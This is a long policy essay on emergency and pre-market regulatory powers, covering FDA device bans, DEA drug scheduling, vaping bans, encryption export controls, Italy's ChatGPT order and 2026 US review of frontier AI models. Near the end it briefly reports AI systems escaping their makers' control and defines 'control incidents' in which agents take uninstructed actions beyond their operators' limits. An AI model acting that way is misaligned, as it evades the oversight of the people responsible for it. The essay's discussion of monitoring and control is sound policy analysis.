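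The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended preparing templates before the next outbreak and looking into whether the government could run all the validation studies itself. It also suggested certifying good laboratories in advance so that they could start using validated tests immediately. This would be faster than reviewing each test during an outbreak and safer than accepting any laboratory that sends an email. But it would have the same weakness as the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot for software, because a good laboratory can still design a bad test. Three of the first seven qualified laboratories had problems with the design or validation of their tests. Certification would therefore work better if laboratories also had to run their tests on a common set of samples before using them on patients.

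### The power to ban a device

The FDA can ban a device that substantially deceives people or presents an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury that better labelling cannot correct. The agency normally proposes a regulation and considers comments before the ban takes effect, but it can apply a proposed ban immediately if the danger is direct and substantial. Once a ban is in force, the FDA can seize the devices, and anyone who sells them commits a crime.

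Before 2020, the agency had used this power only twice, to ban artificial hair fibres for implanting in the scalp and powdered medical gloves. The third ban covered devices that give people electric shocks to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others. In the United States, only the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts used them. It treats people with severe intellectual and developmental disabilities and makes its own devices.

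The center considers the shocks a last resort for patients whom other treatments have not helped. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), some of the center's patients had blinded themselves or suffered brain injuries from their own behaviour. The FDA accepted that some studies showed that the shocks immediately interrupted such behaviour, but found only weak evidence of a lasting benefit. It also listed risks including burns, panic and post-traumatic stress disorder.

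Other people use similar devices to quit smoking, and the FDA thought the risk acceptable for them. A smoker usually controls the device, can stop when it hurts too much and can tell a doctor about ill effects. At the center, somebody else often controls the device, and the patient may be unable to explain what is wrong. The FDA therefore banned the devices only for self-injury and aggression. MedTech Dive reported that the ban came almost six years after the agency consulted an advisory committee about it, and that existing patients had 180 days to change treatment.

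The center and the families of some patients sued, and on 6 July 2021 the court struck down the ban by two votes to one. The dispute was mainly about the phrase "legally marketed device" in a 1997 law, which says that the FDA may not interfere with a doctor's authority to use any such device for any condition. Doctors rely on this law for off-label use, which means using devices for purposes the FDA has never reviewed. The majority reasoned that the shock devices were still legally on sale for smokers, so they were legally marketed, and the FDA could not forbid doctors to use them for something else. If the agency had banned the devices for every purpose, they would no longer have been legally marketed, and the 1997 law would not have protected them.

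The FDA argued that the power to ban a device completely must include the power to ban it in part. The majority disagreed because a partial ban violated a specific limit that a complete ban did not. It also noted that states traditionally regulate medical practice, and Massachusetts already required a court to approve the treatment for each patient.

Chief Judge Srinivasan, dissenting, thought a device could be legally marketed for one use and not for another. The FDA already regulates devices by use. It puts devices that stimulate the brain with small electrical currents in class II if they are for insomnia or anxiety, but in class III if they are for depression. He saw no reason Congress would force the agency either to ban a beneficial use or to tolerate a dangerous one.

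His version is plainly the better way to regulate a product with several uses. It is less clearly the better reading of the law, and he called the majority's reading permissible. He would have upheld the ban because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency that wants to apply a power selectively now has even more reason to get express permission from Congress.

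After the judgment, the FDA could still ban the devices completely, but that would have taken them away from smokers and others for whom the agency had found the risk acceptable, and those findings would have made the ban hard to defend. Officials who can only ban a device completely or not at all are tempted to restrict more than their evidence supports or to improvise a narrower measure that a court may strike down. The EUA statute largely avoids this problem by letting the FDA choose which uses to authorise and on what conditions.

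### Congress changes the law, and the FDA tries again

The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in December 2021, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021). A year later Congress amended the law so that the FDA can ban a device for one or more intended uses. A device banned for a particular use no longer counts as legally marketed for that use, which removes the majority's main objection. (A separate bill to outlaw this use of shocks directly passed the House in 2022 but not the Senate.)

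In March 2024 the FDA proposed almost the same ban under its new power. It estimated that about 50 people had a treatment plan that included the devices, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. The FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal to Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) put the likely cost at $4.59 million a year, mainly for moving those people to another facility if necessary. Nearly 800 people and organisations commented, and most supported the ban, according to Mother Jones' *FDA may finally make it illegal to shock autistic kids as punishment* (2026).

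The FDA under the Trump administration then gave itself more time to decide. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the agency's agenda listed a final rule for May 2026. JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*, a repost of a STAT News article, reported that the month ended without a decision. The amendment established that the FDA could issue a narrow ban but did not require one. The center could still use the devices twelve years after the advisory committee met.

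### From emergency to ordinary authorization

An EUA does not become an ordinary authorization when the emergency ends. A company that wants to keep selling its product has to go through one of the normal review routes and provide the evidence it requires. Many companies will have to do this, because the FDA granted EUAs for more than 600 devices during the pandemic, over ten times as many as in all previous public health emergencies combined.

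BioFire's Respiratory Panel 2.1, which checks one swab for the coronavirus and a range of other respiratory infections, was the first COVID-19 test to move from emergency authorisation to ordinary marketing authorisation. The FDA had authorised it for emergency use in May 2020. In March 2021 the agency granted the company's De Novo request, which allowed BioFire to keep selling the test after the emergency. The decision also opened the 510(k) route to makers of similar tests.

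The whole process took about ten months, roughly as long as each of 23andMe's first two De Novo requests, but hospitals could use BioFire's test throughout. The best argument for combining the two routes is that an EUA can provide access while the company gathers the evidence for a full review. But BioFire was an easy case because it was an established manufacturer that had added the coronavirus to a panel it already sold. Many of the companies that entered the market in 2020 had never been through an FDA review.

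Cancelling hundreds of emergency authorizations on the same day could leave hospitals without equipment they rely on, but letting the authorizations continue indefinitely would give companies little reason to meet the ordinary standard. In 2023 the FDA published guidance intended to avoid both outcomes for COVID-19 devices. The FDA plans to give 180 days' notice before the relevant emergency use authorization declaration ends. A company that wants to keep selling its device should apply for ordinary authorization before that period ends, and its application should include a plan for devices already in use in case the FDA refuses.

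If the FDA has accepted the application for review before the declaration ends, it does not intend to object to continued sales while it decides. In ordinary device review, by contrast, a new product stays off the market while the FDA decides. Allowing sales during review makes sense for a ventilator that has worked well in hospitals for three years, because removing it could do more harm than leaving it in use. It is riskier for a product that few people have monitored. A company with a weak product could also apply mainly to gain time, although the FDA can turn away incomplete applications.

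The FDA used a simpler cut-off for products that had never had even an emergency review. Since 15 November 2021, it has not let additional developers or states use the policies that allowed testing before authorization. The first of those policies had been in place for more than 20 months by then, even though the shortage of patient samples, one of the main reasons for relaxing the rules, had eased considerably by May 2020.

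The timing of the exit also affects how early companies prepare for it. The public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, but the EUAs continued because they depend on the separate declaration. A company could therefore keep selling under the weaker standard and put off the cost of a full study without knowing how long it had. The 180 days after notice may be enough to write an application but not to recruit patients and run a trial. The FDA could reduce this problem by requiring companies, as a condition of the EUA, to collect that evidence from the start, which the statute already allows.

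## Emergency and borrowed powers used on other new technologies

Many new products outside medicine need no review before sale, so officials who become alarmed about one have to look for a legal power to stop it. Congress wrote such a power in advance for new synthetic drugs. Officials relied on laws older than the products when they acted on e-cigarettes, encryption software and ChatGPT.

### Temporary control of synthetic drugs

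The United States controls dangerous drugs by adding them to one of five lists, called schedules. The ordinary procedure requires an analysis of eight factors, a chance for interested parties to comment, and an evaluation by the health department, which can veto the listing. In the early 1980s, this typically took 6 to 12 months after police had identified a new drug. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Touby v. United States* (1991), traffickers used those months to sell "designer drugs", which had effects similar to those of a listed drug but a slightly different chemical structure. The makers did not intend to seek approval, so a pre-market reviewer would have had no application to refuse.

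In 1984 Congress allowed the government to place a drug temporarily in Schedule I, the strictest list of controlled drugs, if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which uses this power on the attorney general's behalf, has to consider only three factors: the history and current pattern of the drug's abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. The DEA must publish its intention and grounds 30 days before issuing the order. It must also consider the health department's comments, but the department cannot block the order. A temporary listing originally lasted one year, or 18 months if the government had begun the ordinary listing procedure, and these limits have since been raised to two years and three years.

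Nobody can challenge a temporary order directly in court. After agents found a laboratory for making the drug Euphoria in their home, Daniel and Lyrissa Touby argued that this bar made the law unconstitutional. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a defendant can contest the order at trial and courts can review a permanent listing later. This is little help to a law-abiding company or laboratory, which could get a hearing only by breaking the order or waiting for the permanent listing.

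Between 2015 and 2017, the DEA issued six temporary orders against nine relatives of the powerful opioid fentanyl, but foreign manufacturers kept evading them by altering the molecule. Deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone more than doubled in a year, to 20,145 in the twelve months to January 2017, according to the DEA's notice in the Federal Register (2017). In February 2018 the agency therefore listed a whole class of substances, defined by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. The order covered compounds that nobody had yet sold in the United States. The DEA argued that such compounds would probably act like fentanyl, and that listing them in advance would deter traffickers from making them.

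The class of fentanyl-related substances contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), this appears to be why the DEA never listed the whole class permanently through its ordinary procedure. Congress instead extended the temporary order, which had a three-year limit, several times and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it began. Some of the substances may be inactive or even medically useful. The 2025 Act provides no quick way to remove them, though several other bills would have.

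An emergency listing can also be slow, even though Congress created the procedure because 6 to 12 months was too long to wait. In December 2025 the DEA wrote to the health department that it planned to list three opioids related to substances in kratom, a plant that some people take for its stimulant or painkilling effects. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) records that the health department replied in January and the DEA published its notice on 6 July. The order took effect on 26 August, more than eight months after the DEA's first letter.

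In October 2026 the Justice Department announced new notices to correct the August order, because one of the three opioids may occur naturally in kratom in trace amounts. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of Justice Announces Updates to Emergency Scheduling Actions for 7-OH* (2026), the health department recommended thresholds that would separate these traces from products with added or concentrated opioids. The August order remains in force until the DEA replaces it.

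Schedule I also restricts research. *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (Jaster, 2026) reports a campaign group's warning that an emergency listing could obstruct work on SR-17018, a compound from publicly funded research into safer pain treatment. Under the 2025 Act, laboratories that already hold a Schedule I registration can continue studying a newly listed drug if they apply within 90 days. Other laboratories must obtain a registration first.

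### New Zealand's approval scheme

In July 2013, New Zealand's Parliament passed the Psychoactive Substances Act, which gave makers of new recreational drugs a legal way to sell them. *A critical analysis of New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (Rychert, 2017) calls the Act the first of its kind in the world. It required companies to prove that a product posed no more than a low risk of harm before selling it. But officials had not yet written the rules for proving this, so 47 products, including synthetic cannabis, received interim permission to be on sale without a formal safety assessment.

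The regulator could revoke a product's interim approval on evidence from the national centres that track poisonings and adverse reactions. It did this to five products in the first nine months, according to IDPC's *U-turn in New Zealand legal highs regulations* (2014). Reports of serious harm continued, but the New Zealand Government said the regulator could not attribute them to particular products and so could not use its powers effectively. If a patient had smoked two brands, for example, the regulator could not easily tell which one had caused the harm. NZ Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation* also blames a shortage of resources at the regulator, which made few decisions and had almost stopped working by early 2014.

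The government announced on 27 April 2014 that it would end the interim scheme. Parliament passed the amendment under urgency, and it took effect on 8 May. It revoked every interim approval at once, required the regulator to order a recall by the end of the next day, and ruled out compensation. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Amendment to the Psychoactive Substance Act 2013* (2014) acknowledged that time pressure had limited its analysis of the effects.

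In theory, a company could still apply for full approval, but at first no application could succeed because the amendment suspended the regulator's duty to consider applications until the new regulations were ready. The regulations on product approvals came into force in July 2014. By then, the amendment had also barred companies from using animal tests, whether from New Zealand or abroad, to show that a product was low risk, which made the required evidence almost impossible to supply.

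Drug developers normally test a new compound on animals before giving it to people, to help show which organs it damages and at what dose. Cell studies cannot yet replace all of these tests, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let volunteers take a drug without the information they provide. The Act barred companies from submitting animal evidence, but they could hardly obtain human evidence without it. Offsetting Behaviour's *Legal highs* (2015) said that this restriction had wrecked the approval scheme, though the rest of the Act was in good shape.

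Scoop's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act passed* (2014) reports that the health minister, Tony Ryall, welcomed the removal of all the remaining products. He still called animal testing in general "necessary", according to Otago Daily Times' *Law banning legals high passes*. Many people would agree that animals should not suffer for a new party drug, but Parliament could have banned the drugs openly if it thought no acceptable evidence was possible. Instead, it kept an approval scheme that no product could realistically pass, and TalkingDrugs found the scheme at a complete standstill three years after it was introduced.

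### E-cigarettes under drug law

When e-cigarettes began arriving in the United States, no federal review route existed for them. The FDA treated them as unapproved combinations of a drug (nicotine) and a device that delivers it, so it had shipments detained or refused at the border. Two distributors, Smoking Everywhere and Sottera, challenged this in court.

In June 2009, while the case was under way, Congress passed a separate law on tobacco products, so the D.C. Circuit (2010) had to decide which law applied. The court held that the FDA could not use drug and device law unless the seller's claims brought the product under it, as *Yes, e-cigarettes are Tobacco Products (Not Drugs/Devices)* (Carvajal, 2010) explains. A company that promised to cure nicotine addiction could still need drug approval, but one that sold e-cigarettes as an alternative to smoking would not.

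If the FDA had won, the drug standard would still have suited e-cigarettes as badly as it would suit cigarettes. A drug must be shown to be effective for a medical use, and an e-cigarette that people use for pleasure has none. The distributors would have faced something close to a ban, even if their products turned out to be much less harmful than cigarettes.

The Tobacco Act's whole-population standard suited e-cigarettes better, but the Act did not automatically cover them. The FDA had to extend it by rule, which it did only in 2016. Nearly all e-cigarettes then needed premarket authorisation, although the agency let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. Manufacturers argued that the FDA should have given them an easier route, but the D.C. Circuit also rejected this argument, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food and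 Drug Administration*.

### The Massachusetts vaping ban

In September 2019, doctors across the United States were treating people with a severe lung disease that seemed linked to vaping. Nobody knew the cause, and the FDA had not yet authorised any e-cigarettes. On 24 September the governor of Massachusetts, Charlie Baker, declared a public health emergency. The state banned the sale of all vaping products, both nicotine and marijuana, until 25 January 2020. WBUR (2019) reported that the ban was meant to give researchers time to find out what was making people ill.

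Vape shops and an industry group sued, saying the ban was destroying their businesses. A federal judge refused to lift it immediately. On 21 October a state judge, Douglas Wilkins, ruled that officials had probably exceeded their powers by imposing the ban without hearing from the public, but he thought ending it immediately would harm the public interest. According to Claims Journal (2019), he gave the state until 28 October to reissue the ban as an emergency regulation and said businesses and the public must be able to comment.

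Wilkins left the ban on marijuana products in place. Cannabis Business Executive (2019) reported that federal evidence by then suggested that products containing THC, the psychoactive substance in marijuana, were the more likely cause. The state still chose to reissue the ban on all vaping products, according to Cannabis Business Times' *Massachusetts Governor Pursues Emergency Regulation for Temporary Vape Ban*. State law limits emergency regulations to three months, so The Daily Free Press calculated that the ban would now end on 24 December unless the state extended it. Massachusetts lifted it earlier that month, after passing a permanent law against flavoured tobacco and vaping products.

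The CDC later found a strong link between the injuries and vitamin E acetate, an oily additive found mainly in THC products from informal sellers, though it did not rule out every other cause. Shops selling nicotine products had therefore probably closed because of an additive they did not sell, and a ban on shop sales could do little about informal dealers. Officials could not have known this in September, when a short ban on all vaping products was defensible. By late October they had much less reason to include nicotine, especially since some vapers might have gone back to cigarettes.

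### Export controls on encryption software

In the early 1990s, Americans could sell strong encryption software at home without review, but they needed a licence to export it because the government classed it as a munition. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide messages from American intelligence agencies. They had good reason to require permission in advance, since nobody can recall code once people abroad have copied it. But many foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, so the controls gave them an advantage over American companies, which often sold weaker versions abroad.

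In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, sent the State Department the code for an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to discuss his work with other researchers, but the department told him he would need a licence. Bernstein sued. The government later moved these export controls to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein extended his lawsuit to the new rules. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in 2026.

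The new rules exempted printed source code, so a cryptographer could send a book of it abroad without a licence but needed one to send the same code on a disk. Putting the code on a website where foreigners could download it could also count as an export. Anyone willing to type in the code from the book could therefore get around the control.

On 25 August 1997, a federal judge held that the rules violated the First Amendment as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority treated source code as a way for cryptographers to express ideas, though it did not hold that all software is speech. According to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the court objected mainly that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no guarantee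 of a prompt decision or review by a court.

The same court withdrew this opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government relaxed the rules and let people post publicly available source code after notifying officials. Bernstein had by then waited more than seven years for a rule that let him publish freely. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question, so the withdrawn opinion is a guide to how judges may think about such controls but does not bind them.

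### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without needing approval from any European regulator. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check whether users were children. Waiting for a full investigation would have let these practices continue for months.

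OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante published a list of changes that would let the service return, including clearer information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore ChatGPT on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. The dispute was short mainly because the company knew which changes to make and could make them quickly.

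However, the Garante could examine only issues covered by data protection law. ChatGPT could have met all its conditions and still given dangerous medical advice. The order was a reasonable response to the risks to people's data, but it could not replace a safety review of the model.

The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) lists among the reasons OpenAI's lack of an adequate legal basis for training and its failure to inform users properly. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

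The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). European law normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment in March 2023, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, but it had set one up in Ireland by the time the Garante imposed the fine. The urgent order had produced changes within a month, but the legal questions behind it remained unanswered after almost three years of further proceedings.

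### A checklist for emergency measures

Acting at once is reasonable when people will be harmed while officials gather more evidence, or when the harm will be hard to reverse. But a decision made quickly and on little evidence is more likely to be wrong. Six questions help to judge whether an emergency measure will allow its mistakes to come to light and be corrected:

1. Does the government state what triggered the measure? A specific trigger, such as a number of injuries or a security flaw, lets people check later whether the danger has passed.
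2. Has it shown the affected party its evidence? The party may know of an error or an easier solution, but it needs enough detail to reply.
3. Is the scope no wider than the hazard? If officials do not yet know which products are dangerous, they may have to start broadly and narrow the measure as they learn more.
4. Does the measure expire on a fixed date? Renewal should require new evidence, because otherwise officials can keep extending it without learning anything.
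5. Can the affected party appeal quickly to someone independent? A ruling after several years may help other companies, but it will come too late for a small one that has had to stop selling.
6. Is there a defined way out? The government should say what the party has to do, and check that it is possible.

| Measure | Trigger | Evidence | Scope | Expiry | Appeal | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
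| US temporary drug listing | Imminent hazard | DEA publishes its analysis | Usually named drugs, but a whole class for fentanyl | Two years, or three with an extension | Mainly as a defence to prosecution | Lapses without an extension or permanent listing |
| New Zealand, 2014 | Continuing reports of harm | Not tied to particular products | Every interim product | None | None against the Act itself | Approval, but with evidence almost impossible to supply |
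| Massachusetts, 2019 | Lung injuries | Case counts, but no known cause | Every vaping product | Four months, later shortened | Court ruling within a month | None for a single product |
| US encryption controls, 1990s | General security concern | Little for the applicant to answer | Included academic work | None | Slow and limited | A licence at officials' discretion |
| Italy, 2023 | Data breach and suspected violations | Order listed the suspected violations | Data of people in Italy | None fixed | Courts | Published list of changes |

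The table omits the FDA's import refusals because the agency was applying what it believed was ordinary drug law. The refusals failed at an earlier step because the agency did not have the power it claimed.

A measure should not pass just because it does well on most of the six questions. New Zealand's amendment had a clear trigger, but a company could do nothing to get its product back on sale. The Italian order had no fixed expiry, but this mattered less because OpenAI could end the restriction by making the required changes. A way for a company to end a restriction is especially valuable when the company can fix the problem itself. When the cause is unknown, as it was in Massachusetts, no company can offer a fix, so a short expiry with regular reviews of its scope is more useful.

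The second question is hardest to satisfy when the evidence is secret, as it may be in a national security case. The government could still give the company a summary and let a judge see the rest. If it refuses, the company cannot tell whether officials have found a real danger or misunderstood the product.

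## What review a frontier AI model gets before release, and where the gap lies

As of December 2026, an AI company in the United States can release a frontier model without any federal official's permission. Federal testers can examine the model first only if the company lets them. Some U.S. states make developers publish safety documents. The European Union can restrict or withdraw a model after its release, and China requires an assessment before a service opens to the public. In some places the gap is that the government cannot require a review, and in others it is that the government can require one but has no standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

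### Federal reporting and testing before 2026

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies training very large AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, how they protected the models' weights, and what their safety tests had found. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report but did not have to wait for an answer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

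Testing was always voluntary. In 2023 the Biden White House got leading developers to promise to test their systems before public release, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new federal AI Safety Institute access to their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its scientists could look for dangerous abilities and tell the developer what they found, but they could not delay a release.

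### The executive order of 2 June 2026

By the spring of 2026, frontier models could find flaws in important software that people had overlooked for years. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before others got access, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tech Policy Press reported that some Trump administration officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI".

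The president called off a first signing of the executive order because he did not want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. The version he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

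Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers review. Section 3(a) requires a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials must set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models exceed it. The order calls models above the threshold "covered frontier models".

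The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to such weapons.

Under section 3(b), a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If officials received a model on 1 March and the partners on 31 March, and the partners then spent a month repairing their systems, the public would get it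 at the end of April.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, so the order did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

| Part of a review route | What the June order provides |
| --- | --- |
| Entry test | A classified threshold for cyber capabilities, applied by the NSA director |
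| Evidence standard | None in the order itself |
| Time limit | Government access for up to 30 days |
| Decision | None; the developer may release the model whatever the tests find |

The order therefore does not create a complete review route. A company that submits its model receives no clearance, and the order gives it no rights it could enforce in court if officials kept the model too long or leaked its secrets.

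It makes more sense as a way to give defenders a head start. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration's summary of its order, begins with protecting government networks. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate repairs to software flaws, and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. If a model can find thousands of flaws, letting defenders use it a few weeks before attackers do could prevent a lot of damage, even if nobody decides whether the model is safe. But this benefit depends on how quickly defenders can make repairs, and a small hospital may need much longer than 30 days.

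### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished by 1 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August, and that the framework would probably resemble the tests already under way. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

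Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Three people connected to the order told Axios that it covers closed models and exempts open ones, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). They also described secure testing facilities and limits on the developer's own staff using the model during the 30 days. These accounts are anonymous and reported second-hand, so the details may be wrong.

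If the exemption is real, it is a strange choice, because nobody can recall an open model after release. Officials may have exempted open models because the most capable models have generally been closed. That pattern suggests few open models will exceed the threshold, but it doesn't justify ignoring one that does.

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to do well on them, and to withhold detailed lists of successful attacks, which would help criminals. It has much less reason to hide which kinds of ability it tests, how long each stage takes, or what it expects a developer to do after a bad result. Ropes & Gray warned in June that developers might not know in advance whether their models met the threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on it. Publishing the standard could also save time, as published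 guidelines seem to have done in FDA device reviews.

Secrecy also affects competition. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had shown it to a selected group of companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company that has seen the framework can prepare the right staff and evidence before its model is ready, but a newcomer has to guess what it will need. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and obtained 132 pages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read them and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

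### Two OpenAI models

Around the time of the export controls on Anthropic, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary rule.

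The request to OpenAI may have been justified. An informal request is also quick, and officials can withdraw it as soon as the company fixes the problem. But a phone call from the White House, unlike an FDA refusal, does not have to come with written reasons, and other developers learn little from it about what would make the government intervene again.

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did go through the new review. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in early September that OpenAI had submitted the model and that the process was "productive", CBS News reported. Neither OpenAI nor the government has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the testers found a serious problem, whether OpenAI corrected it, or whether the two sides disagreed.

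### Can a company refuse?

The administration presents the scheme as a partnership. It says it is working "hand-in-hand with American industry" and contrasts this with Biden's approach, which it considers top-down, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The legal text supports this account, since a developer that declines breaks no law and faces no penalty under the order.

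Levi and colleagues expect that companies that refuse may still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, becoming trusted partners or getting early access to federal security resources. TechTarget adds that businesses with federal contracts may in practice have to take part. These pressures are fairly ordinary. A large customer can reasonably insist on a test before it buys, and a company that does not want the government's business can ignore the request.

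Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a senior member of the president's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The institute thinks this may be jawboning, in which officials threaten unspecified penalties to get an agreement they could not legally order. It also worries that a future administration could use the same methods against a company whose model it considers biased or "too woke".

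Londoño, also at Cato, had earlier called the federal tests a licensing system in disguise. The tests do put similar pressure on developers, but a licence also gives its holder some protection. A company that has met the conditions can sell its product unless the regulator finds grounds to withdraw the licence. A developer that cooperates with the federal review could submit a model, wait 30 days, fix every problem the testers mentioned, and still face an export control order the next day.

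Other critics think the order is too weak. Representative Don Beyer criticised it for still letting companies release powerful models, and Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. These critics and Cato can both be right. A cautious company that depends on federal contracts may feel it has no choice but to take part, while a reckless company, which needs review most, may skip it because it thinks the government is unlikely to act.

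The best evidence would be a company openly declining and a government doing nothing about it. But participation is confidential, so a refusal might never become public. Publishing a list of participants, as the EPA did for its nanomaterials programme, would be a simple first step.

### The September accord and its auditors

After reports in September that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Grok's developer, which SpaceX now owns. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* gives the accord's formal title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

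On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

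External auditors could catch problems that a company's own staff miss or would prefer not to report. But none of these milestones requires a company to hold back a model until the auditor is satisfied. The company also hires the auditor, who may hesitate to give a major client bad news. A public authority would have to recognise the auditors, and be able to reject bad auditors, for their work to count as pre-market review. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

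On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. It recommends a risk assessment before training, testing or deployment, and advises companies to go ahead only when their leadership is satisfied, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. For now, this leaves the decision with the developer. The shared definition should make reports from different companies easier to compare, and a later mandatory standard could build on it.

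### Who would do the testing

The main civilian testing body has a small budget and no permanent director. CAISI, which officials recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. According to the Associated Press, that is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the parent institute has been filling in since.

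The centre has stopped publishing its safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Either could happen, but the arrangement is more worrying while the centre isn't publishing, because softened findings would be harder to detect.

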